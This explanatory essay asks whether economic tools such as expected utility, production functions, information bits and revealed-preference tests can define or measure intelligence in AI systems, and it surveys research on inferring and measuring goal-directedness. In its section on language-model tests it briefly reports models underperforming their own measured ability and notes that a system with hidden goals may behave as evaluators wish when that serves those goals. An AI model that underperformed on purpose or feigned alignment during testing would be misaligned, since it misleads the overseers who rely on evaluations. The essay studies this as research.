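# Can economic concepts define or measure intelligence in AI systems?

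## The question and the terms it needs

Economists have tools for describing how well people and firms turn what they have into what they want. Expected utility describes choice under uncertainty, production functions relate output to inputs, and prices put different goods on one scale. AI researchers have borrowed these tools, along with the bit from information theory, to define intelligence in machines and measure how much a given machine has. It is not obvious that the tools work for these purposes. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question on a blog in October 2008 without settling it.

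The answer matters more now than it did then, because people use such numbers to compare AI systems, forecast progress and propose limits on it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the whole industry should use log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, on average. On OpenAI's main evaluation data the figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, to below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki would like developers to agree on levels that they will not pass until they understand and monitor their models better. Mint's *Explained* (2026) quotes his hope that perplexity could supply "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". He did not propose a first limit or a date, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on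 AI development* (2026).

Legislators have mostly used a cruder measure, the amount of computation needed to train a model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (2025) reports that a bill introduced that year by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10²⁵. Critics have called such thresholds arbitrary. In ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024), the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asks what happens if curing cancer takes a model of that size. In the same article, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defends the operation count as roughly the best indicator available, though neither man equates it with intelligence.

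Perplexity at least describes what a model can do, but it has also drawn objections. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider different labs' scores directly comparable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), welcomes the figure but complains that it covers only pretraining, the first phase of building a model, and so misses at least half the picture. His objection assumes some idea of what the whole picture includes.

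### Definitions and measures

A definition gives the meaning of a word, while a measure is a procedure that yields a number. "Physical fitness" might mean the capacity for sustained effort, and a doctor might measure it by how far a patient runs in twelve minutes. A strong cyclist with a sore foot will do badly on the test, and the doctor can call the result misleading because fitness is defined independently of the test.

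The psychologist Edwin Boring gave up the separation between defining intelligence and measuring it in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes his line among seventy-odd entries from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. His definition is easy to apply, but it implies that no intelligence test can ever be wrong, and that two tests that rank the same people differently must be measuring two different intelligences.

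Legg and Hutter found no standard definition of intelligence, but they found common features: an agent interacting with an environment, success with respect to some goal, and the ability to adapt to different goals and environments. They summarized these as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this definition into a measure, someone has to choose the environments, decide how to score success in each, and decide how much weight to give each one.

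*Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* (2020), an essay on the blog Economics from the Top Down, argues that a definition of intelligence must come first. It criticises psychologists for taking an everyday word that covers an arbitrary range of human behaviour and trying to extract a universal quantity from it. The essay instead defines intelligence as computation. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, argues that a working definition that conveys some information is enough to begin with, since people talked sensibly about self-driving cars before anyone had defined the term exactly. That seems right for beginning a discussion, but less suitable for a legal threshold, where a number determines whether a system has any duties.

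### The borrowed terms

When a program plans routes for a delivery van, an urgent parcel might arrive today, arrive tomorrow, or get lost. A *preference ordering* ranks these outcomes, with today above tomorrow and tomorrow above lost, but doesn't specify how much better one is than another. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, say 10, 6 and 0. An observer can then describe the program's choices as seeking higher numbers on average, even if the numbers don't appear anywhere in its code.

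*Expected utility* is that average. For each action, multiply the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(action) = Σ p(outcome, given the action) × u(outcome)

Suppose the fast road offers a 70% chance of delivery today and a 30% chance of losing the parcel. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The slow road is certain to deliver the parcel tomorrow, which is worth 6, so a program that maximises expected utility takes the fast road. If delivery tomorrow were worth 8 instead, the ranking of the three outcomes would be the same, but the program would take the slow road. Economists use numerical utilities because a ranking alone does not determine the best choice under risk. The standard formal treatment goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their 1944 work also gave game theory its first general mathematical form, according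 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*.

The *bit* is a unit from information theory. An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so halving the probability adds one bit. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit, a correct guess among eight equally likely doors carries three, and a one-in-a-million event carries about twenty. Yudkowsky's own proposal, optimisation power, measures in bits how unlikely a good result would be by chance.

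A *production function* gives output as a function of the amounts of each input. Suppose a depot owns three vans. One driver delivers 100 parcels a day, two deliver 180 and three deliver 240. The average for three drivers is 80 parcels each, but the third driver adds only 60. The *marginal value* of an input is the value added by one more unit of it, so if each parcel earns the depot $2, the marginal value of the third driver is $120 a day. At a wage of $150, the depot should not hire a third driver, even though the average driver brings in $160. A fourth driver would add nothing unless the depot bought a fourth van. For quantities that vary smoothly, economists write the same idea as a partial derivative, the rate at which output rises with one input while the others are held fixed.

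The depot's sums are easy because one parcel counts the same as another. A resource is *fungible* if its units are interchangeable, as dollars are and as processor cycles mostly are. Ideas are not fungible. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, his challenge to the economists, Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out that two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, so every worthwhile piece of information is unique. If someone writes an essay by drawing on a thousand memories, there is no obvious way to count the inputs or the outputs.

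The last pair of terms concerns rankings. A *total ordering* places any two things above, below or level with each other, as heights do. A *partial ordering* leaves some pairs without a verdict. Imagine three systems that use identical resources, with scores out of 100 for route planning and for translation:

| System | Route planning | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 90 |

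A beats B on both tasks, so A ranks above B however the tasks are weighted. Neither A nor C beats the other on both tasks, so their order in an overall score depends on the weights. With equal weights, A leads 75 to 70. If translation counts for three quarters of the total, C leads 80 to 72.5.

### The exchange of October 2008

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson were debating how AI would change the world in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), posted on 27 October, Yudkowsky described a powerful intelligence as something that steers events toward outcomes it ranks highly, and suggested measuring in bits how small a target it hits. Hanson asked in the comments how this differed from wealth and power, which also help people reach otherwise unlikely goals.

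The next day, Yudkowsky proposed that intelligence is efficient optimisation across domains. The words "across domains" exclude Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else, and beavers, which build dams but not hives. "Efficient" excludes natural selection, which produced both bees and beavers but only through millions of real-world trials, most of which an engineer could have ruled out in advance. He suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

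Hanson rejected this approach. Economists who study a productive system ask how its output on a particular task varies with each input and each feature of the system, rather than dividing output by a single quantity called "resources". They describe this relationship with a production function. Human IQ can be treated as one feature of a brain among several, and researchers have studied how people's output varies with it when other inputs stay within a normal range. Even that is hard, he said, and it is harder to group many different tasks and inputs into a few sensible totals and then decide which features deserve the name intelligence. He did not see how to extend the exercise to arbitrary systems on very wide ranges of tasks.

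On 29 October Yudkowsky granted that dividing by resources was naive, and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering of minds instead of a number. He asked economists in general how production theory could do better, given four difficulties. Inputs and outputs made of information are mostly not fungible. He wanted to observe a whole system's intelligence and utility function, not assume them. He wanted to compare systems that have different utility functions. And he could not assume any particular division of a mind into internal tasks, or any correct price for its internal resources. Market prices did not satisfy him, because somebody has to do the valuing.

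Hanson asked instead what economists would gain from a general notion of intelligence. He agreed that the word means something for people today, because when healthy humans work alone on test problems, one dominant factor accounts for much of the variation between them. But he thought it an open question whether the concept applies much more widely. Computer scientists find the distinction between hardware and software much more useful than "intelligence". To predict the next century, he would start with the concepts economists already use for long-run economic growth, or perhaps those biologists use for ecosystems. He thought somebody might improve on these with a clear, broad concept of intelligence, but that nobody had done so yet.

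Yudkowsky replied on 30 October that economists take for granted what he wanted to explain. A factory repeats a car design many times, but a mind first has to find that design among an enormous number of arrangements of steel that are not cars. Designers differ in skill, but they all have human brains, which work in roughly the same way.

Much of the disagreement arose because the two men wanted different things. Hanson's production function is meant to explain why output differs among systems whose inputs and outputs we can already count. Yudkowsky wanted a property that people could attribute to an unfamiliar system before agreeing on what its output is. Hanson's method has long been used in practice within its limits, while Yudkowsky's had no such record in 2008, although it addresses a question closer to the one people now ask about AI.

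Both sides shifted somewhat. In 2013 Yudkowsky, in *New report*, announced a paper that treated AI self-improvement in economic terms, as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. These returns are how much more a mind gets back when it uses its computing power and ability to improve itself. Hanson became more definite about what he expected in place of a general essence. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he holds that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones.

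### What a good definition should do

Yudkowsky's post of 29 October includes the tests that he thought any definition of intelligence should pass. They apply just as well to the proposals of other people, his opponents included:

- It should separate function from form. A machine that nobody can tell from a bird can certainly fly, but this is no help to someone building an aeroplane. Yudkowsky had the same objection to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a human.
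- It should give quantities. An engineer needs to know how much lift a wing produces, and how much more the aircraft needs, and a verdict of "flies" or "does not fly" answers neither question.
- It should not be tied to humans. An IQ test for machines would resemble a flying test with its norms set by the average pigeon.
- It should allow comparison between systems that have different goals.
- It should let an observer recognise intelligence from what a system does, without assuming its goal beforehand. The observer may treat simple goals as likelier than contrived ones. Hardly anyone should conclude from a lottery draw that the lottery wanted those six numbers.
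- It should leave room for creative shortcuts. Outside the rules of chess, taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand is a perfectly good way to win.
- If possible, there should be a practical test for it.
- It should stay near the impressive thing that humans sometimes do. A system that can build a star-sized power plant ought to score very high, and one that could not build a wooden wagon, even with hands and the wish to do it, ought not to.

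These requirements do not all fit together, and Yudkowsky said that the practical test conflicts with two of the others. It conflicts with allowing shortcuts because a test must specify a task and some rules, and the rules may exclude the cleverest solution. It also conflicts with comparing systems that have different goals, because a test rewards a particular result, and a system that pursues a different one will do badly however capable it is. For example, a chess program that is extremely good at losing on purpose would finish last in a tournament.

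Not being tied to humans conflicts, more mildly, with staying close to what impresses them. *Measuring Optimization Power* explains why what impresses people is a poor foundation. People give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even though a chimpanzee might never find one. They also count a program that solves a thousand problems as a single achievement, writing the program. Such judgements depend on the judge's own mind, so Yudkowsky used human feats only as a check at the extremes.

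Because of these conflicts, Yudkowsky gave up the practical test. He wrote that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for a real-world problem, just as nobody can compute exact expected utilities for one, and he offered it as an ideal that workable methods might approximate. That is a respectable choice for a theorist, but a regulator or a developer comparing models cannot do without a practical test. Boring's definition has the opposite problem, since it provides a test but little else. Yudkowsky thought the main trouble with production functions would be comparing different goals and recognising intelligence by observation. Output has to be defined before anyone can write it as a function of inputs.

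### Why average utility cannot be the measure

A utility function can represent a system's goals, and expected utility is the average utility the system achieves. Using expected utility to measure the system's intelligence is difficult because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary.

The van program gets a utility of 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 for an undelivered one. A route that works 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8, and a route that works 60% of the time has 0.6, so the program picks the first. Multiplying both utilities by 5 and adding 3 turns 0 and 1 into 3 and 8. The routes' expected utilities become 7 and 6, and the program still picks the first. In general, for any positive number a and any number b, replacing u with a × u + b changes every expected utility from EU to a × EU + b, because the probabilities add up to 1. The best action therefore stays the best.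 The two sets of numbers describe the same preferences, so no choice the program could make would show which set is the real one.

Suppose a chess program wins 90% of its games, with utility 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. It averages 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the van program on the first scale. If the van program's utilities are changed to 3 and 8, its average rises to 7 and it overtakes the chess program, although it delivers no more parcels than before. Economists have long had the same difficulty comparing people, since a person's choices don't determine the size of their satisfactions relative to anyone else's.

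The average is still useful for a single system with one unchanging utility function. If the van program moves from the 60% route to the 80% route, its average rises on every permissible scale. The fractional improvement is still meaningless, because the average rises by a third on the first scale (0.6 to 0.8) and by a sixth on the second (6 to 7).

If the scale is fixed by convention, with 0 for each system's worst outcome and 1 for its best, a system's score depends heavily on which outcome is counted as worst. Suppose a lost parcel has utility 0, a late one 5 and a punctual one 10. If the program always delivers late, it scores 0.5. Adding a van crash with utility −90 to the possible outcomes widens the range from 10 to 100 units and raises the score for the same late deliveries to 0.95.

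An agreed scale would also not account for difficulty. A chess program that beats beginners nine times in ten averages 0.9, and one that beats Kasparov one time in ten averages 0.1, but few people would call the first more intelligent. Both examples also rely on knowing that a chess program is trying to win, which its makers can confirm. With an unfamiliar system, an observer has to infer the goal from its behaviour.

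## Working out what a system is trying to achieve

The standard way to reason from behaviour to goals is Bayesian. The observer starts with a prior, which is a probability for each goal the system might have. Then the observer multiplies each one by how likely the observed behaviour would be if the system had that goal:

P(goal, given the behaviour) ∝ P(goal) × P(behaviour, given the goal)

The prior has to favour simple goals, because anyone can invent a goal that fits any sequence of events perfectly. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives the example of a lottery that draws 6-39-45-46-48-36. One could explain the draw by supposing that the lottery wanted those numbers to win and always gets what it wants. That explanation makes the draw certain, so no rival can predict the draw better, and only a very low prior can keep us from accepting it.

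### When a goal is worth attributing

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a more exact test, based on describing events in as few bits as possible. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is adds bits to the description, so it is worth including only if it shortens the rest by more bits than it adds.

The lottery fails this test. If it draws six numbers from 49, there are about 14 million possible results, so reporting one takes about 24 bits. Naming the six numbers as the lottery's goal takes the same 24 bits, plus a few more to say that it had a goal. A coin that always lands heads fails for a different reason. "It wants to land heads" compresses the record, but "it always lands heads" compresses it equally well without giving the coin a goal.

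A delivery van can pass this test. Suppose it makes 100 trips, each ending at one of eight addresses. Listing the destinations takes 3 bits a trip, or 300 bits in total. Stating that the van goes to the address on the parcel might take 40 bits, after which the destinations need almost no more bits, provided the recipient can read the labels. If the van sometimes goes to the wrong address, the message must also include how often, which the level of power specifies. Yudkowsky calls the saving in bits an epistemic profit.

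As long as the roads stay open, a list of turns can replace the goal as a description of what the van does. If someone starts closing roads at random, the van still arrives, but the list no longer matches its route. Yudkowsky thinks goals work better than mechanical descriptions when disturbances make the intermediate steps unpredictable but leave the outcome predictable.

A reader's comment under the same post points out that an unlikely success is not always evidence of a goal. If any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a result worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though it would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

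### Three explanations of a left turn

A robot that turns left at each of twenty T-junctions may have the goal of going left and be choosing well. It may instead have the goal of going right and reliably pick the worse option, or it may have no goal and turn left out of habit.

All three explanations predict twenty left turns with certainty, so the evidence does not favour any of them. An observer who starts by giving them probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30% will end with the same probabilities. The turns do count against pure chance, since a robot that tossed a coin at each junction would turn left all twenty times only about once in a million attempts.

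Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They were working on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) equals the observed policy.

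They assume the best case for the observer, who already knows the environment and the complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up, so further watching cannot help. Even so, for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, they choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy.

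This result is not very surprising, because it allows absurd planners. The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Any pair that fits can generate the policy by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three pairs come very close to that minimum, because each consists of the policy and a line or two of extra code. For the robot, they are the three explanations above:

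| Explanation | Reward for left | Reward for right | How it chooses | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants left | 1 | 0 | Highest reward | Perfect |
| Wants right | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward | As bad as possible |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Left, whatever the rewards | Nothing to judge |

Realistic explanations have a similar problem. Any sensible account of a person's goals and biases predicts the same behaviour as a version in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, because the two reversals cancel out. The reversed version is hardly longer as a program, so choosing the simplest program does not reliably distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites. Counting running time as well as program length does not solve the problem.

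Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the realistic account is more complicated than the three degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human biases are full of odd details, which a faithful planner has to include. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The theorem assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, which seems a mild condition. In practice, few observers would believe that a robot always chooses what it likes least, but their doubt comes from prior assumptions about planners rather than from the robot's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to recover the reward function, and the planner complicated that task. Someone measuring intelligence wants to recover the planner, and the table shows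 that the same behaviour can count as flawless or as the worst possible, depending on the reward function assumed.

Yudkowsky described a version of this problem in 2008. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had pointed out that a well-run AI should balance its resources so that moving a little computing power from one task to another would bring no gain. An observer who assumes this balance can infer the relative value of resources to a mind from how it trades them off. But if a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, memory may really be twice as valuable to it, or it may be half as good at using its processors. Yudkowsky saw no way to tell a cleverly balanced mind from a stupid one from the balance alone.

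### Ways round the problem

Economists usually get round the problem by assuming rationality. Revealed preference, their method of inferring what people prefer from what they choose, works only if people mostly choose what they prefer. On that assumption, the robot wants to go left. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this is often a reasonable approximation, but warn that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. A weaker version assumes only that people are more likely to choose better options. This allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, since a person who makes the same error every day will appear to want its result. An observer can separately test whether a system's choices are consistent enough to fit a utility function.

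An observer can also change a system's surroundings and watch how it responds. If the robot has been turning left towards a charger, moving the charger to the right should make it turn right, whereas a robot turning left out of habit would keep doing so. This test is good at separating goals from habits, but it cannot separate a goal from its opposite, because a robot that wants to avoid chargers but always chooses the worst action would follow the charger too. Arghal, Chen and colleagues note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that experiments can identify a goal in principle if the observer can design the environments and the agent sees everything relevant, maximises utility and generalises perfectly to new environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

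Examining a system's internals may reveal its goal when its behaviour is consistent with more than one. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if he has the last two tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the tens. The two goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether the decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if the variable labelled as her estimate of the cards really was one. In a neural network nobody has labelled the variables, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

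The remaining option is to assign the goal, by telling the system what to do and scoring how well it does it.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Some researchers ask only how useful it is to describe a system as pursuing a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns his idea into a calculation. It describes a system both as a device that maps inputs to outputs and as an agent that pursues a goal with some rate of error, then compares how well the two descriptions predict the system's behaviour.

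They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the square in front of it. An agent could have any one of the balloons as its goal. Both descriptions started with a probability of one half. Converted from natural logarithms to bits, the cost of describing each path was:

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
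|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The saving of about 10 bits on the direct route to the magenta balloon makes an agent roughly 940 times as probable as a device. The slow route also looks like an agent's, so the method can recognise a goal that a system pursues badly. A hundred random choices among four directions would take 200 bits to record without any theory, so neither description helped with the last path.

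The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by allowing only four goals, all chosen by the researchers. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that without such restrictions, a device can contain a program that does an agent's planning, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that program to the description. They suggest that also penalizing computing time would weaken this equivalence between agents and devices.

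MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To find how far a system pursues a utility function U, they construct a model policy for every average utility that is achievable. Each model is as random as it can be while achieving that average, so it assumes nothing further about the system. Then they take the model that best predicts the system and compare it with random guessing:

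MEG = max over models m of E[ Σ ( log m(decision, given what the system observed) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here n is the number of options at each decision, the sum runs over the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. For a single decision, the models give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × EU(action)). At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large, the choice is almost always the best action.

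In their simplest case, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts "towards" with probability 0.8. Using base-2 logarithms, its average score is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72, while random guessing scores log₂ 0.5 = −1. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. (With natural logarithms, as in the paper, the first two figures are 0.19 and 0.69.)

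MEG avoids the scaling problem that rules out average utility as a measure, because doubling every utility halves the best β and leaves the model's predictions unchanged. But β can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores a full bit. We can therefore tell from the score that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse likes it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this odd can give the score a negative sign when behaviour is worse than random.

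The researchers also tested MEG on a small grid with a cliff, where wind sometimes pushed the agent off course. As they widened the target from one square to four, the score of the best possible policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9 in natural-log units, with a low of 16.8 at three squares. Lower scores on easier tasks make sense for detecting goals, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. But this also means that MEG depends on the task as well as the system. Longer tasks with more options allow higher scores, so scores can be compared only between systems given the same task.

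If the goal is unknown, the method searches a set of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. These functions must not depend on the system's own actions. Otherwise the robot at the T-junctions scores a full bit for every left turn, because "turn left" counts as a goal it pursues perfectly. If the functions leave out something the system does care about, the score is misleadingly low. The calculation also requires access to the environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough.

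Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from examples of mice in a maze that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If every path leads into a black hole, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole looks exactly like one that wanders at random. If two mice are competing for cheese, one that moves away from it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. It is also hard to tell whether a mouse's goal is a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal-directedness score describes only how well a particular model fits a system.

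Much of this is right, and Orseau and colleagues had already called their definition relative to the observer. The measures can still be useful, because two observers who agree on the possible goals and the environment should reach similar scores. But they cannot claim to have discovered the system's goal without assuming anything about it.

### Tests on language models

For language models, researchers have mostly assigned the goal and asked how hard the model works towards it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of its own ability that a model uses:

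GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose a random choice of two blocks gives a tower 15 cm high, and a model that could build a 17.5 cm tower using its full ability builds a 17 cm one. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.8. A weak model can score 1 by using its full ability.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. In a text-based world of three to five blocks, the models had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, or divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions they had to measure the blocks first, with a typical error of 10% of a block's height, and could repeat this as often as they liked. In others, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and a 20% chance of bringing up an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.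 The researchers ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks. To estimate each model's full ability, they tested its component skills separately and simulated what a model with those skills could achieve.

Most models performed below their own ability, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests the score reflects the model as well as the task.

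The result assumes that the models perform as well as they can on the component tests. If a model underperforms there too, the study will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The study also did not test for goals that the models might have acquired in training. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once may be making less than full effort on the tower task, or it may be competently pursuing brevity.

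In 2026, Arghal and colleagues followed with a study that also looked inside the model. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. The model had to reach a goal square, and they compared each move with the best available one. Accuracy fell as the grids grew larger and more cluttered. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not simply favouring certain directions.

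They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were steps towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It may have acquired some attraction to keys, or it may be bad at noticing when a key has no purpose, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

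The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. This helps with one part of the problem, because a bad move on the real grid may be a good one on the model's rough map. An evaluator who can read the map can attribute that error to perception rather than to a different goal. The method has so far worked for one model on a simple task where everything was visible.

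### What assigning the goal gains and loses

Nearly all AI tests assign the goal. A prompt states the task, or an environment supplies rewards, and the evaluator scores the outcome. This removes the main ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If somebody tells the robot to turn right and it keeps turning left, it has failed the test, and the evaluator does not have to infer its goal. Assigning the goal also sets a common scale, so anyone can compare several systems on the same task.

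This approach assumes that the system has adopted the goal. Without that assumption, a low score could mean that the system was unable to do the task, did not try very hard, or was trying to do something else. A high score is good evidence of ability, because few systems complete a difficult task by accident, but it does not show what the system would do if left to itself. Arghal and colleagues observe that a system with different goals may still behave as its evaluators wish when doing so serves its own goals.

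Assigning goals also means giving up Yudkowsky's hope of recognising intelligence by observation. The method works on systems that accept instructions, including most of what AI companies sell. It is of little use for natural selection or an economy, two cases he wanted a definition to handle, because nobody can assign either one a task.

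## Testing whether its choices are consistent

Economists can test whether choices are consistent without assigning or guessing a goal. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, judged the quality of people's decisions by whether there is any utility function that those decisions maximise. If there is none, it is hard to see what stable aim the choices could have served. By this standard, an intelligent AI system could have any goal, but its choices should at least be consistent with one another.

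### What the axioms require

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences between gambles, and it rests on four axioms. For the delivery van, whose parcel may arrive today, arrive tomorrow or get lost, they come to this:

- *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the program prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. It never lacks a verdict.
- *Transitivity.* If it prefers today to tomorrow, and tomorrow to lost, it prefers today to lost.
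- *Continuity.* Since tomorrow lies between the other two outcomes, some gamble between today and lost is exactly as good as tomorrow.
- *Independence.* Adding the same risk to both options leaves the preference alone. If the program prefers the fast road, it still does when both roads carry an extra 10% chance of the same breakdown.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if ranking gambles by the expected value of some utility function gives the chooser's own ranking. The proof works by constructing this function. In the parcel example, we can set the utility of a lost parcel to 0 and of delivery today to 10. If the program is indifferent between certain delivery tomorrow and a 60% chance of delivery today (with a 40% chance of loss), then delivery tomorrow must have a utility of 6. The independence axiom lets us replace delivery tomorrow with that gamble wherever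 it appears, so every option reduces to a single chance of delivery today. The slow road becomes a 60% chance and the fast road is a 70% chance, so the program takes the fast road.

The preferences need not be sensible. A program that liked losing parcels could satisfy all four axioms.

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that violations cost money. Suppose a program that books delivery slots prefers morning to afternoon, afternoon to evening, and evening to morning, and will pay $1 to move to a slot it prefers. It starts with the evening slot. A trader offers it the afternoon slot for $1, then the morning for $1, then the evening for $1. The program accepts each trade and ends up with its original slot and $3 less. After a hundred rounds it has lost $300. Economists call this a *money pump*. The loss depends on a trader offering these trades and on the program not looking ahead,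 since a program that anticipated the third trade could refuse the first.

### The test on budgets

Economists often test real choosers by giving them a budget to spend on two goods, with prices that change from round to round. Buying one bundle when another was affordable reveals a preference for the bundle bought. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out contradictions between rounds. If the choices show, directly or through a chain of choices, that the chooser likes X at least as much as Y, it must never buy Y when X would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices passes this test exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits them all.

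Here is a chooser that fails:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Other bundle | What it would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (2, 5) | 12 | (5, 2) | 9 |
| 2 and 1 | (5, 2) | 12 | (2, 5) | 9 |

In the first round, the chooser bought (2, 5) even though (5, 2) was cheaper. In the second, it bought (5, 2) even though (2, 5) was now cheaper. Both times, it bought more of whichever good was more expensive. A trader could have bought each bundle in the round where it cost 9 and sold it to the chooser for 12 in the other round, for a total profit of 6.

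Afriat also devised an efficiency index to measure how bad a failure is. The index is the largest fraction e at which the contradictions disappear if we assume the chooser could afford only bundles costing up to e times what it spent. At e = 0.8 the limit is 0.8 × 12 = 9.60, so the other bundle, at 9, is still affordable and the contradiction remains. Just below e = 0.75 the limit is under 9, and neither purchase reveals a preference over the other bundle. The index is 9/12 = 0.75, which economists interpret as wasting up to a quarter of the budget. A chooser with no contradictions scores 1.

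The index depends only on the worst contradiction, so one careless pair of choices among twenty-five can produce a low score. Andrews (2026, *Revealed Rationality*) notes that the index can also equal 1 when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the one bought. Drawing the prices at random avoids this. The budget test is also weaker than the four axioms, because a chooser can pass it while violating independence.

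### People and an early GPT

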